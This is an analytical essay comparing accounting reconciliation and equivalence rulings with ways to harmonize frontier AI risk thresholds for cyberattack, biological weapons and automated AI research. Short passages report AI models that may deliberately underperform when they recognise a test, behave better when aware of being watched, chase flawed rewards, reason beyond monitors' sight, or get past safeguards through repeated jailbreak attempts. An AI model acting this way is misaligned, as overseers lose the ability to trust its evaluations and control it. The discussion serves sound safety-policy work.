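Atkins, who had voted for the exemption, began to question it after he returned to the SEC as chair. In Paris on 10 September 2025, he warned that the SEC might have to review the 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". The SEC had named stable funding as a consideration in 2007. Hundreds of foreign companies have used the exemption, according to To Vima's *SEC signals possible end to IFRS reporting break for foreign firms*.

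The dispute concerns the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent organization. Its revenue in 2024 was £67.6 million, with about 61% from voluntary contributions and the rest from income such as licence fees. In 2021 the foundation announced a second board, which writes sustainability reporting standards. Atkins argued that this expansion must not distract the foundation from funding the IASB, and that accounting standards must not become a "backdoor" for political or social goals. The foundation replied that it funds the two boards independently and that neither board's standards require companies to use the other's. It was also working on a long-term funding strategy.

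Atkins' concern about funding is legitimate, because a board that depends on donors might be reluctant to offend them. But a reconciliation statement would not give the IASB any money. It would protect American investors if the quality of IFRS declined, and until then it would pressure the foundation by making IFRS more expensive to use in the United States. In August 2026 the foundation announced plans to strengthen both boards, as Cohn (2026) reports in *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul*.

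The 2007 exemption therefore depended on conditions outside the accounts, such as how the other standard-setter is run and who funds it. A regulator that stops asking for reconciliations has to keep checking those conditions, because it no longer receives figures that would show the two sets of rules diverging.

### A reconciliation for GPT-5.5

None of the AI laws described so far requires a developer to show how its finding on a model would change under another developer's threshold. The description of such a statement here is an inference from Form 20-F. GPT-5.5 is a suitable example because OpenAI rated it High for cybersecurity and the public test results are unusually detailed. The statement would start with that rating and end with a finding under Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative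 AI.

| Line | Public evidence | Likely effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's finding | High | Starting point | |
| Baseline | **Not public:** how often the same attackers would succeed without generative AI | Lowers the finding | **Unknown** |
| Actor | **Not public:** who would use the model for attacks, and with what skills | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Test budget | 2 of 10 complete attacks with 100 million tokens. **Not public:** the result with a larger budget | Raises the finding | **Unknown** |
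| Safeguards | OpenAI's rating required safeguards before release. **Not public:** how many attackers they stop | Lowers the finding | **Unknown** |
| Google DeepMind's finding | **No figure** for "severe scale" | **Cannot be determined** | |

To fill in the baseline line, an evaluator would need to know how people do on the same task with ordinary hacking tools, because Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI, including older models. The line would be easier to fill in if Google DeepMind compared new models with older ones. No model released before 2026 completed the simulated attack, so GPT-5.5's result would then be an increase from none to 2 in 10.

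The actor line is blank because the model carries out the simulated attack by itself, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would help a beginner more than an expert. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't name an actor either, but the expected harm depends on how many people would try an attack and how skilled they already are.

For the test budget, the direction is fairly clear. Models get further with more tokens, so a well-funded attacker might do better than the published result. Evaluators could fill this cell by running the test again with more tokens, which makes it the easiest of the four to fill.

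Safeguards are the hardest line of a reconciliation statement for outsiders to check. Anterola and colleagues conclude that third parties can partly check a cyber threshold with standardized tests, but need audit access to check a developer's claims about its release conditions. Auditors would have to know how often identity checks let the wrong person through, how often users get past monitoring, how well the model resists jailbreaks, and how easily attackers could steal an account, buy access through someone else or copy the weights. Developers publish some of this information, such as OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra. But the share of jailbreak prompts a model refuses doesn't measure the share of attackers it stops, because an attacker can keep trying until one prompt works.

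Reconciliation works better in the other direction, toward OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview, so the entry for its own finding would be blank. But the zero-day exploits the model wrote with little human steering in Anthropic's tests seem enough to meet OpenAI's definition of High. They need no adjustment for the baseline or the actor, because OpenAI's definition specifies neither, and OpenAI judges safeguards separately from the rating. An outsider can therefore conclude with some confidence that OpenAI would have rated Mythos Preview High, even though nobody can tell from public evidence whether GPT-5.5 would cross Google DeepMind's threshold.

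The difference comes from the type of threshold, since developers publish much more about capability than about the attackers, targets and safeguards that determine harm.

### Why accounts add up and thresholds don't

BASF could add DM 69 million for construction interest and subtract DM 66 million for pensions because both amounts are in marks. The lines in the GPT-5.5 statement are a success rate, a type of person, a number of tokens and a share of attackers stopped. Even if OpenAI published all of them, nobody could add them up, because there is no common unit for a larger token budget and a better identity check. The statement also starts and ends with a category instead of an amount, so it can't show how far above or below Google DeepMind's threshold a model rated High would be, whereas BASF's reconciliation shows that its profit rose by 4.2%.

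The lines also affect one another. The size of the safeguards adjustment depends on the attacker, because a filter that stops most beginners may hardly slow down an expert. Accounting has some similar links, such as the effect of other adjustments on deferred taxes, but accountants can calculate them from tax rates. For AI safeguards, someone would have to measure the effect separately for each type of attacker.

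Finally, a developer may need to run new tests to apply another company's threshold, and the results can vary from run to run. Daimler-Benz needed new calculations for its American listing, but it could base them on transactions that had already taken place.

A statement without a total could still be useful, although this is also an inference. It would publicly show which missing measurements prevent two findings from being compared. Daimler-Benz and BASF moved their own methods towards US GAAP when they had to publish the differences, and developers might similarly start to measure what they would otherwise have to mark as unknown. The first entries to ask for are results at several token budgets and the success rates of people working without AI, since evaluators can obtain both without revealing how a developer's safeguards work. To produce a total, the two developers would also need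 to express their thresholds in a common unit, such as expected deaths or financial losses per year.

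## Converting thresholds to a common measure

Anterola and colleagues propose a common measure for AI misuse, the harm a model can be expected to add in a year. They count it in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological weapons. For automated AI research they measure the speed of AI progress instead, because faster research has no single route to harm. In each area they look for a minimum threshold that all developers would share, though any developer could set a stricter one. They arrive at one rule for cyberattacks and another for automated research, but none for biological weapons.

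### Expected harm from cyberattacks

For each type of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

An analyst calculates the harm from each type of attack in a world with the model and in a world without AI, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The sum of these differences is the harm the model adds.

For phishing, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface, and that attackers make 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. The original 80 million attempts cause the same harm in both cases, so the added harm is 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

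| Type of attack | Harm without AI ($ billion) | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 | 20% | 12% | 19.2 |
| Common malware | 40 | 15% | 12% | 7.2 |
| Business email fraud | 85 | 15% | 20% | 15.0 |
| Ransomware against small firms | 55 | 10% | 30% | 8.25 |
| Ransomware against large firms | 100 | 10% | 60% | 12.0 |
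| Data theft from large firms | 50 | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Attacks by the most advanced groups | 90 | 2–5% | 1% or less | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | | | 67.9 |

The low-skill attacks in the first four rows make up $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion.

Nearly all of these inputs are the authors' stated assumptions. Only the $500 billion total comes from an outside estimate of the global cost of cybercrime, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm rises in proportion, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The authors chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to the total. Because the total includes spending on defence as well as losses from successful attacks, the assumed harm per attack is probably too high.

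The 60% success rate against large firms comes from tests on a simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. Another estimate in the paper is 8.4%, the product of estimated success rates for each phase of such an attack. Using that rate would lower the two rows for large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The model also leaves out any benefit from AI to existing attackers or to defenders. If existing attackers' phishing success also rose from 10% to 12%, the total would increase by $16 billion. Companies already use AI to filter phishing, and if defensive AI prevented three quarters of the low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

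The total hardly depends on the ability the simulated attack measures, which is a more serious problem for setting thresholds. It is $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the attack, because the low-skill rows in the table stay the same. All three models would exceed an expected-harm threshold of $1 billion. A threshold of $60 billion would separate Mythos Preview from the other two, but only by relying on the weakest numbers in the table.

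The calculation is more informative about how to release a model. It multiplies the public figure by an assumed level of exposure for each type of access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with weights to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
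| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

For vetted access, the assumed exposure ranges from 0.1% of the public level for the least skilled attackers to 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The paper cites no source for these percentages, so the table can't show that vetting works, but it can be used to calculate how effective vetting would have to be. To bring the total below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9), and an auditor could look for evidence that it had. The $1 billion figure comes from the Californian and New York definitions of catastrophic risk, but those laws count damage from a single incident, whereas the total here is yearly and made up mostly of small crimes.

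Accountants also include estimates in accounts, such as the expected credit losses on a doubtful sale, and can later compare them with what customers paid. This suggests that figures for expected cyber harm would likewise become more credible if the incident reports that new laws require led to better estimates of attempts and losses.

### The proposed cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues base their cyber floor on a simulated 32-step attack rather than on the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 completed the attack, and they treat the first completion as a real change in ability. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards when the "Clopper–Pearson lower bound" on the model's completion rate exceeds zero. The test would use 100 million tokens per run, a fixed setup and a number of runs registered in advance.

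A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a test result. At the usual 95% level, the lower bound is the true success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did. If a model succeeds in one of 10 runs, the lower bound is 0.25%, because a model with that true success rate has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs.

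A model with a true rate of zero could never complete the attack, so any success puts the bound above zero. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion". The bound was meant to keep the outcome from depending on a single lucky or unlucky run, but it still does. The chance of triggering the floor is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the model's true completion rate and n is the number of runs.

| True completion rate | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
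|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would stay below the floor in 60% of 10-run tests but only 8% of 50-run tests. The paper doesn't specify the number of runs. If each company registered its own number, the one with the fewest runs would have the most lenient floor without breaking any rule.

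A small number of runs is also poor evidence that a model is safe. Anterola and colleagues list the models with no completions in 10 runs as having a success rate below 5%, but 0 in 10 fits any true rate up to 31%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 16 of the 32 steps on average, which is better evidence that it was well below Mythos Preview.

One alternative is to require a lower bound above 5%, which would take 3 completions in 10 runs or 7 in 50. Mythos Preview would meet that requirement with its 6 completions, but GPT-5.5 would not with its 2. The paper favors zero because someone would have to defend the choice of 5%. But any rule based on the lower bound requires proof that a model is dangerous, so a developer can benefit from testing less. The opposite rule would require the developer to show that the upper bound is below 5%, which takes 72 runs without a completion, so a developer that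 tested less would have to apply the safeguards.

Whichever rule developers choose, they all need to use the same number of runs, computing budget and test setup, fixed in advance. Every run has to count, or a company could repeat a 10-run test until it got a zero. The computing budget matters because a model that fails with 100 million tokens may succeed with more. The test setup includes the tools the model can use, the hints it receives, its starting point in the network and whether its safeguards are switched off.

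This floor is the lowest of a planned series. Two models crossed it in April 2026 and later ones are stronger, so it probably no longer separates one leading model from another. The higher floors would cover models that discover unknown flaws by themselves and models that break into well-protected targets from start to finish. To measure how well models discover flaws, Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, but they set no pass mark. The best success rate they cite on it is about 20%.

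### Why biological weapons yield no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues find that the developers' lower thresholds are already worded similarly, and that the obstacle is a lack of evidence. Analysts can count attempts and losses from cybercrime because it happens every day, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they have no record they could use to correct their estimates.

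Tests of the models don't fill the gap. A floor would need a test that new models have not already mastered, that several organizations have validated, and that covers the whole path to an attack. No test was found that meets all three conditions. The nearest candidates are Anthropic's trials with human participants, which compare people's work with and without the model. Scores with help from Claude Opus 4 were 1.82 times those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The apparent decline may not be real, because the trials were small, the figures have no margins of error, and a model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform.

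The paper therefore offers only wording for a future floor. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates thousands of times to reflect their uncertainty. A model would cross the floor if it more than doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulation runs (the 90th percentile). Its help would count only at the stages that now stop most attackers.

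This wording handles uncertainty cautiously, but it sets the floor by a ratio rather than by expected harm. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance and doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance would both cross the floor, though the second adds ten thousand times as much risk. Developers would still need an estimate of the starting chance, which nobody has.

### Testing the speed of AI progress

The test for automated AI research has three steps: score each of a company's leading models, work out how fast the scores rose in a baseline period, and compare the latest rate of improvement with the baseline rate. A company reaches the floor if its models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline over at least three months.

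For the scores, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and stays useful as long as some of those benchmarks remain hard. They apply the test to Mythos Preview with figures from Anthropic's own version of the index:

- Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 357 days later, scored 138. The baseline is 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
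- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, 134 days later, scored 161. This is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
- The ratio is 43.6 ÷ 16.4, or about 2.7, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross the floor.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the speedup to last "several months". The paper interprets this as three months, which makes the gain equal to that of Anthropic's threshold, double speed for a year. Three months at five times the normal speed bring 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months. A year at double speed brings 24 months of progress, also a gain of 12 months. But the thresholds aren't equivalent, because a company that progressed at double speed for three years would gain three extra years without ever reaching the fivefold speedup.

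The choice of baseline can decide the result. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index, found that the best scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Anterola and colleagues' baseline runs from March 2024 to February 2025, almost entirely after that change. If the baseline came from the slower years before it, and Anthropic's models had sped up by the same 90%, it would be about 8.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview's ratio would be about 5.1, enough to cross the floor. Anthropic's earlier policy used 2018 to 2024 as its reference period and OpenAI uses 2024 alone, so the two companies would start from different baselines unless they agreed on one.

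Later figures suggest that the floor is lenient. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 points in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. That is about 42 points a year, just over two and a half times the baseline. This rate would not have triggered the floor, even though Anthropic told the SEC in November that it had met its own threshold of an observed or expected doubling.

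The authors accept that their test is retrospective. A model's score reflects work done before that model existed, so any acceleration it causes will show up only in its successors' scores. The test also doesn't show whether AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI combines its index with data on training computation to distinguish gains due to more computing power from gains due to better software. But people improve software too, so this would narrow down the cause without establishing whether it was AI.

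Dividing one speed by another also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. If the step from 151 to 161 is harder than the step from 122 to 132, the ratio understates the acceleration. A benchmark index ranks two models more reliably than it measures the gap between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

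### Training compute

Legislators already use compute as the measure. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on compute assume developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Companies were instead turning to models that use more computation to reason when they answer a question.

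Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable available, used fewer than 10^26 operations each, 机器之心 reports. If Anthropic counts operations as California law requires, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would bring more models under the law for now, but as algorithms improve, capable models would fall below that threshold too.

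Anthropic also disclosed that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute its models took. Compute is easy to verify with access to a developer's records, but evidently much harder without it.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a different measure, perplexity, to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability is one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

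OpenAI published its own figures to start the comparison. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

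Loss has advantages for this purpose. It summarizes many abilities in one number, doesn't reach a maximum the way a benchmark score does, and may give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

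The objection with the clearest evidence is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in capability scores.

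Kaplan also argues that loss would be easy to game. A developer could change the final phase of pretraining, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. The measured loss would look worse, but the finished model would be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing, whereas lowering a capability score without manipulating the measurement means selling a worse product. This is a strong argument against loss, though it makes capability scores sound harder to game than they are. A developer could measure the score before the last round of training, or give the model better tools after the measurement.

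The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a flawed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak support because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also acknowledges that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which monitors can't read.

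OpenAI's proposal partly answers the first objection, since the limits would also draw on other measurements. Before Kaplan wrote, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had already argued that perplexity misses "at least half the picture", but still thought it highly useful for tracking one company's models over time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks the share of AI development done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures.

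A more basic difficulty for harmonization is that companies' losses are not on the same scale. Anthropic's reported loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show that Fable is three times better at predicting text, because the companies use different test texts and may divide them into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Developers could solve this by reporting loss per character on a shared text that none of them had trained on. Someone independent would have to keep that text secret, and it would have to be large. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its own test set is small.

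### Choosing between the measures

A useful common measure should track harm, be hard to game and be open to outside checks. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Tracks harm | Resists gaming | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Directly, if the inputs are right | Poorly, since developers can choose convenient assumptions | Only with audit access |
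| Completed network attacks | Fairly well, for one kind of attack | Well, if runs, budget and setup are fixed | Yes, with access to the model |
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Partly | Only with the developer's records |
| Capability index | Loosely | Fairly well | Yes, for released models |
| Perplexity | Loosely, and not after reinforcement learning | Poorly | Only with access to the model before its later training |

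The measure closest to harm is the hardest to check, and the easier ones are weak evidence of what kind of harm to expect. A capability index can rise because a model has improved at mathematics, which doesn't make it better at hacking. The simulated attack is the best of the five measures for a threshold that triggers safeguards against cyberattack. An index or perplexity is more useful for deciding when to run such tests.

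Capability indices also need common rules. Anthropic's version uses a different set of benchmarks from the public version, so a score of 161 on one doesn't correspond to 161 on the other. In the comparison Kaplan published, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. That could make Claude look stronger even if nobody intended it.

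Kaplan proposes combining several measures: loss as an early warning, a capability index after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research and how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for AI research, to leave time for those tests. The waiting period would close the largest gap in the table, because the public can't test the models most likely to speed up research.

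Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out figures such evaluators could check, including the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The last figure depends on how work is classified, so two companies could use the same computing power for the same work and report different totals. If a rule limited the computing power companies use to make models more capable, they would have a reason to label some of that work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose categories meant to withstand such relabelling, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Classifying work in this way resembles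 choosing whether to expense or capitalize development costs, although this comparison is an inference.

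## Equivalence decisions

Under an equivalence decision, a company prepares only one set of accounts, and the regulator compares the rules. The European Union needed such decisions because it planned to extend its IFRS requirement to foreign companies on its stock exchanges from 2007. A Japanese manufacturer with shares listed in Frankfurt would have had to restate its accounts or take some other remedial step unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, ruled that Japanese rules were equivalent.

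### The investor test

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1569/2007* (2007), foreign accounting rules may count as equivalent if they let investors assess a company's finances and prospects much as they would under IFRS, so that investors "are likely to make the same decisions" about buying, keeping or selling its securities.

Under this outcome test, a difference between a foreign standard and its IFRS counterpart matters only if it could change what an investor does. Rule-by-rule matching would require the two standards to have the same content. In the example of the invented company that spent $20 million on development, an investor who sees a first-year profit of $10 million may sell shares they would have kept if the reported profit had been $25 million. If a note explains that the IFRS treatment would add $15 million, the investor can make the same decision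 under either set of rules, and the rules can stay different.

The Commission had asked the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a body of national market regulators, for technical advice in 2004. CESR's *Technical Advice on Equivalence of Certain Third Country GAAP* (2005) covers the Canadian, Japanese and American rules in force on 1 January 2005. Although the test for equivalence was about outcomes, most of the evidence came from comparing the standards directly. CESR concentrated on differences that are common in practice or that accountants and financial professionals knew to be important, and judged which were significant. It did not give investors two sets of accounts and observe their decisions.

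CESR advised that all three sets were equivalent as a whole, provided that companies made additions to compensate for a limited list of differences. It called these additions remedies and proposed three types.

| Remedy | What the company adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure A | An explanation of how it treated a transaction, sometimes with figures | Employee benefits in all three countries |
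| Disclosure B | The effect on profit or equity of using the IFRS treatment | Development costs in Japan and the United States |
| Supplementary statement | Condensed accounts that correct for one missing IFRS requirement | Subsidiaries that local rules leave out of the group's accounts |

Disclosure B is in effect one line of a reconciliation statement. CESR rejected a full reconciliation because research suggested that markets usually price information well once companies disclose it. CESR also dismissed many differences as not significant, including the definition of "probable" in the rules on provisions.

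The advice had a large gap because CESR assumed that companies in the three countries followed their own rules. It described how each country enforced its rules, relying mainly on what the countries reported, but did not check whether the enforcement worked. It warned that standards would not protect investors without what it called "filters", such as competent auditors, good corporate governance and active regulators.

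FEE, the federation of European accountants, suggested considering an interim period in which companies would not have to provide remedies, since the rules were likely to converge. In December 2006 the European Commission (2006) put off its decision and let companies use Canadian, Japanese or US rules for two more years while the standard-setters worked on the differences.

### Japan and the Tokyo Agreement

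Japan had tried to shorten CESR's list before it was final. Its financial regulator, the FSA (2005), attended CESR's public hearing in May 2005 with a delegation from private organizations, and sent a letter asking CESR to drop or reduce the remedies for Japanese rules. CESR removed a few Japanese differences after receiving more information, according to its press release (CESR, 2005). But 26 issues remained, and JICPA, the Japanese institute of certified public accountants, reports that Japan's 2006 work plan set out the progress it expected to make on them by the start of 2008.

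One of the most demanding remedies concerned mergers. Japanese rules allowed some merging companies to add their old balance-sheet values together, a method called pooling of interests. Under IFRS, one company counts as the buyer and records the other's assets at current values. A Japanese company that had used pooling would have had to publish supplementary accounts showing the IFRS treatment. CESR recommended that Japan and the IASB deal with mergers early.

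In August 2007 the Accounting Standards Board of Japan (ASBJ) and the IASB announced the *Agreement on initiatives to accelerate the convergence of accounting standards*, known as the Tokyo Agreement. They agreed that by 2008 they would eliminate the differences for which CESR had advised remedies, or provide compatible standards. By 30 June 2011 they would deal with the other differences they had identified, except where the IASB was already working on a major new standard that would take effect after that date.

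The scope of the first deadline therefore came directly from the European advice. To meet it, the ASBJ had to issue three standards by the end of 2007 and eight by the end of 2008, according to CESR (2007). In March 2009 the ASBJ reported that it had finished this part on schedule (The Global Treasurer, *ASBJ and IASB Meet to Review Progress in Achieving Convergence*, 2009).

The EU's advice did not start Japanese convergence. The two boards launched their joint project in March 2005, three months before CESR completed its advice, and their agreement cites the growing acceptance of IFRS in major economies. But a general aim to converge doesn't settle which differences to address first or when the work is finished. CESR's list gave the boards a finite set of tasks to work on before the Commission's coming decision. The match between the list and the agreement is good evidence that the European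 process decided what Japan did first.

### China and India

The 2007 regulation also let the Commission accept rules that it had not yet found equivalent, until the end of 2011 at the latest. A country could qualify by publicly committing, before 30 June 2008, to converge with IFRS or adopt it before 31 December 2011. A converging country also needed a comprehensive programme and the resources to complete it. The Commission had to review regularly whether the programme still met these conditions and amend its decision if not.

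The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 December 2008* (2008) used both routes. The Commission later amended it twice, and the last column shows the results.

| Country | Ruling in 2008 | Position after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Equivalent from 2009 | Equivalent |
| Japan | Equivalent from 2009 | Equivalent |
| China | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Equivalent from 2012 |
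| Canada | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Equivalent from 2012 |
| South Korea | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Equivalent from 2012 |
| India | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Accepted for financial years starting before 1 April 2016 |

In its press release, the European Commission nevertheless described all six sets of rules as equivalent and said it would review the situation of China, Canada, South Korea and India by 2011.

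China's standards looked very similar to IFRS because the authorities had derived them from it. But Chinese companies had used them only since January 2007, and most of CESR's information came from the IASB and the Chinese finance ministry. CESR advised the Commission to postpone a final decision until it had evidence that companies and auditors were applying the standards properly. CESR had required less in 2005, when it assumed proper application in Canada, Japan and the United States. The difference is defensible because China lacked those countries' long record of applying their standards.

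Temporary acceptance gave regulators time to investigate. CESR's successor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), did so on site in China in January 2011. The European Commission's *State of play on convergence* (2011) concludes that China had substantially achieved convergence and that its authorities had improved the monitoring of companies. However, ESMA gathered its information in meetings with China's finance ministry and securities regulator, which both had an interest in a favourable finding.

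India's promise proved less reliable. In 2007 its government and accountancy institute committed to adopting IFRS by the end of 2011. By mid-2011, the Commission's staff were unsure whether India would adopt IFRS or write a national version with carve-outs in areas such as agriculture, financial instruments and real estate. India then postponed the change, and the Commission extended its acceptance to the end of 2014.

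The next extension was shorter. The European Commission's *State of play on convergence* (2015) describes repeated delays, significant differences from IFRS and limited experience of enforcement. The Commission gave India until 31 March 2016 instead of the end of 2017, and Commission staff called this the "last opportunity". The date matched India's own plan for all listed companies to switch to the converged standards for accounting periods starting from 1 April 2016.

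Both extensions came late. IAS Plus' *European Commission prolongs equivalence mechanism for third-country GAAPs* (2012) reports that the first took effect retroactively from January 2012. The European Commission adopted the second in September 2015 and applied it from 1 January because the earlier period had already expired. An expiry date puts pressure on a country only if the regulator seems willing to let equivalence lapse. The Commission twice extended India's equivalence rather than make Indian companies restate their accounts or leave European markets.

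### Whether the rulings are political

The Commission's own texts offer some support for the view that these rulings were political. Under the preamble to the 2007 regulation, any equivalence decision must leave European companies free to use IFRS in the other country. In the 2008 decision, the Commission gave the end of the SEC's reconciliation requirement as a reason for accepting US GAAP. But the SEC's requirements for German companies don't affect whether European investors can understand an American company's accounts.

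The technical advice changed too. For the 2005 advice, the Commission had asked for an assessment independent of any convergence project. In December 2007 CESR recommended accepting US GAAP largely because the FASB and the IASB were converging their standards, and it chose not to fully update its earlier comparison.

Both points have good replies. Reciprocity was a condition added to the investor test, and it spared European companies the cost of reconciling their accounts abroad. CESR also had a practical reason for relying on the joint programme: the boards were rewriting their standards, so any detailed comparison would soon have been out of date. Because the Commission had to publish its decisions and CESR published its advice, outsiders can see where a ruling went beyond the evidence. For example, CESR stated that it had no evidence of how Chinese companies were applying their standards.

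These replies are more convincing for the temporary rulings than for the American one, which has no expiry date. The American ruling depended partly on a joint programme that the boards began to wind down in 2013, yet the version of the decision in force in 2015 still lists US GAAP as equivalent. The decision's articles require the Commission to report quickly if a foreign country makes European companies reconcile their accounts again. They do not require a similar report if US GAAP and IFRS diverge, although the preamble calls for the Commission to monitor the foreign standards. In 2005, CESR had suggested that standard-setters could tell the Commission every year or two whether their new standards were converging or diverging.

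### Deference clauses in AI law

California's SB 53 includes a small equivalence mechanism for reports of critical safety incidents. In the text published by Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare to the office that it intends to follow the federal document, and California treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standards. The office must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

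A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standards violates California law. A developer would therefore make a normally voluntary guidance document binding on itself by choosing it as its way of complying.

New York's clause, in the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate, is almost identical to California's, but it requires a developer that reports to federal authorities to send the state a copy at the same time, which California does not. If developers reported only to federal authorities, California's office might not see the incidents it has to summarize each year for the governor and legislature. It would also lose the easiest way to check whether the federal rule was working, much as standard-setters lost evidence when the SEC stopped asking for reconciliation statements.

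Both clauses apply only to incident reports, not to the duty to publish a safety framework. They also apply only to federal rules, so California can't use its clause to accept reports made under New York's law, even though New York's deadline is shorter and its definition of an incident is nearly the same. A developer covered by both states' laws has to report to both.

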